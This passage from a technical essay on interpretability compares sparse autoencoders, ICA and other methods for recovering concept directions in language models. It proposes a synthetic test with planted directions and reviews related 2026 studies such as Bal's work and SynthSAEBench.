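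Miller and colleagues trained an SAE of this size with a penalty on overlaps and inserted it into the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They froze its dictionary and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. In one test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. They tested 12 features for first names and report that a stronger penalty made such changes more isolated, without significantly affecting accuracy on school mathematics.

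Since every activation passes through the SAE and the model was trained around it, the later layers have to use its features. The experiment is evidence that one can build a model whose features are easier to change separately, but we can't learn from it which directions Gemma used before the fine-tuning.

### An experiment that could decide

A fair comparison of the four assumptions needs a model whose writing directions and their effects on the output are fixed in advance. Some concepts should have no effect on the output, so that a method can't pass by recovering directions the model ignores. Researchers would apply all four kinds of method to the same activations, adding environment labels or a second layer's activations where a method requires them, and include DAS for comparison.

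A test would judge each recovered direction by its predicted effect. If a direction is supposed to represent French, adding it should raise French by 1 and leave formality unchanged. The test should measure every output, since a score for French alone would miss an unwanted change in formality. It should also keep activations within their natural range and include hidden pathways that researchers can switch off, as in Liu and Chen.

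The planted data should satisfy each assumption in some conditions and violate it in others. The two-concept example already gives predictions for the violations:

| Planted condition | Method that should fail | Direction it returns | Effect on French and formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and formality have a correlation of 0.5 | ICA | a1 + 0.5 a2 instead of a1 | +1 and +0.5 instead of +1 and 0 |
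| Every formal text is French | SAE | a1 + a2 instead of a2 | +1 and +1 instead of 0 and +1 |
| French influences formality, and only the variance of French changes | Comparison of variances | a1 + 0.5 a2 instead of a1 | +1 and +0.5 instead of +1 and 0 |
| A layer computes formality partly from French | Eigenvectors across layers | a1 + 0.5 a2 instead of a1 | +1 and +0.5 instead of +1 and 0 |

If a method failed when its assumption held, the cause would be the algorithm or the amount of data. The comparison would also need two sizes of model, because standard ICA and the eigenvector methods return at most d directions, whereas people use SAEs to find more than d.

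No published study seems to have run the whole experiment, but several have run parts of it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) comes closest for the sparsity assumption. Bal trained SAEs on a small network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions, found the SAE direction closest to each feature, and tested it by deletion and steering. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched units were never active when their feature was present, although their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true ones. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 were inactive.

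Some of these failures involved pairs of features with opposite writing directions. One SAE unit can match both if the comparison ignores signs, but it is active for only one. Deleting the unit then doesn't affect the other feature, but steering along the same line with the correct sign does. So an SAE can find a direction the model uses even when its encoder doesn't detect the feature.

Other tests with planted directions have measured recovery but not effects on an output. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) supplies large synthetic datasets whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. The version that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes has 16,384 known directions and scores an SAE by how closely its directions match them. On these data, a more elaborate encoder improved reconstruction without learning the true features. In *Sanity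 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE explained 67 to 73% of the variance in synthetic activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. The CARE experiments on stability across environments planted directions among real GPT-2 activations but reported classification accuracy.

Even the full experiment would not show which assumptions real models satisfy, because its designers would choose how often concepts occur together and how their variances change. Miller and colleagues' procedure could reduce this problem. It gives a real language model a known dictionary that its later layers must use, and ordinary text determines which concepts occur together. But it forces every activation to be a combination of at most 20 features, which favours sparse methods. Researchers could build a second model around d directions, with no limit on how many are active, and check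 whether the same methods succeed on both models.
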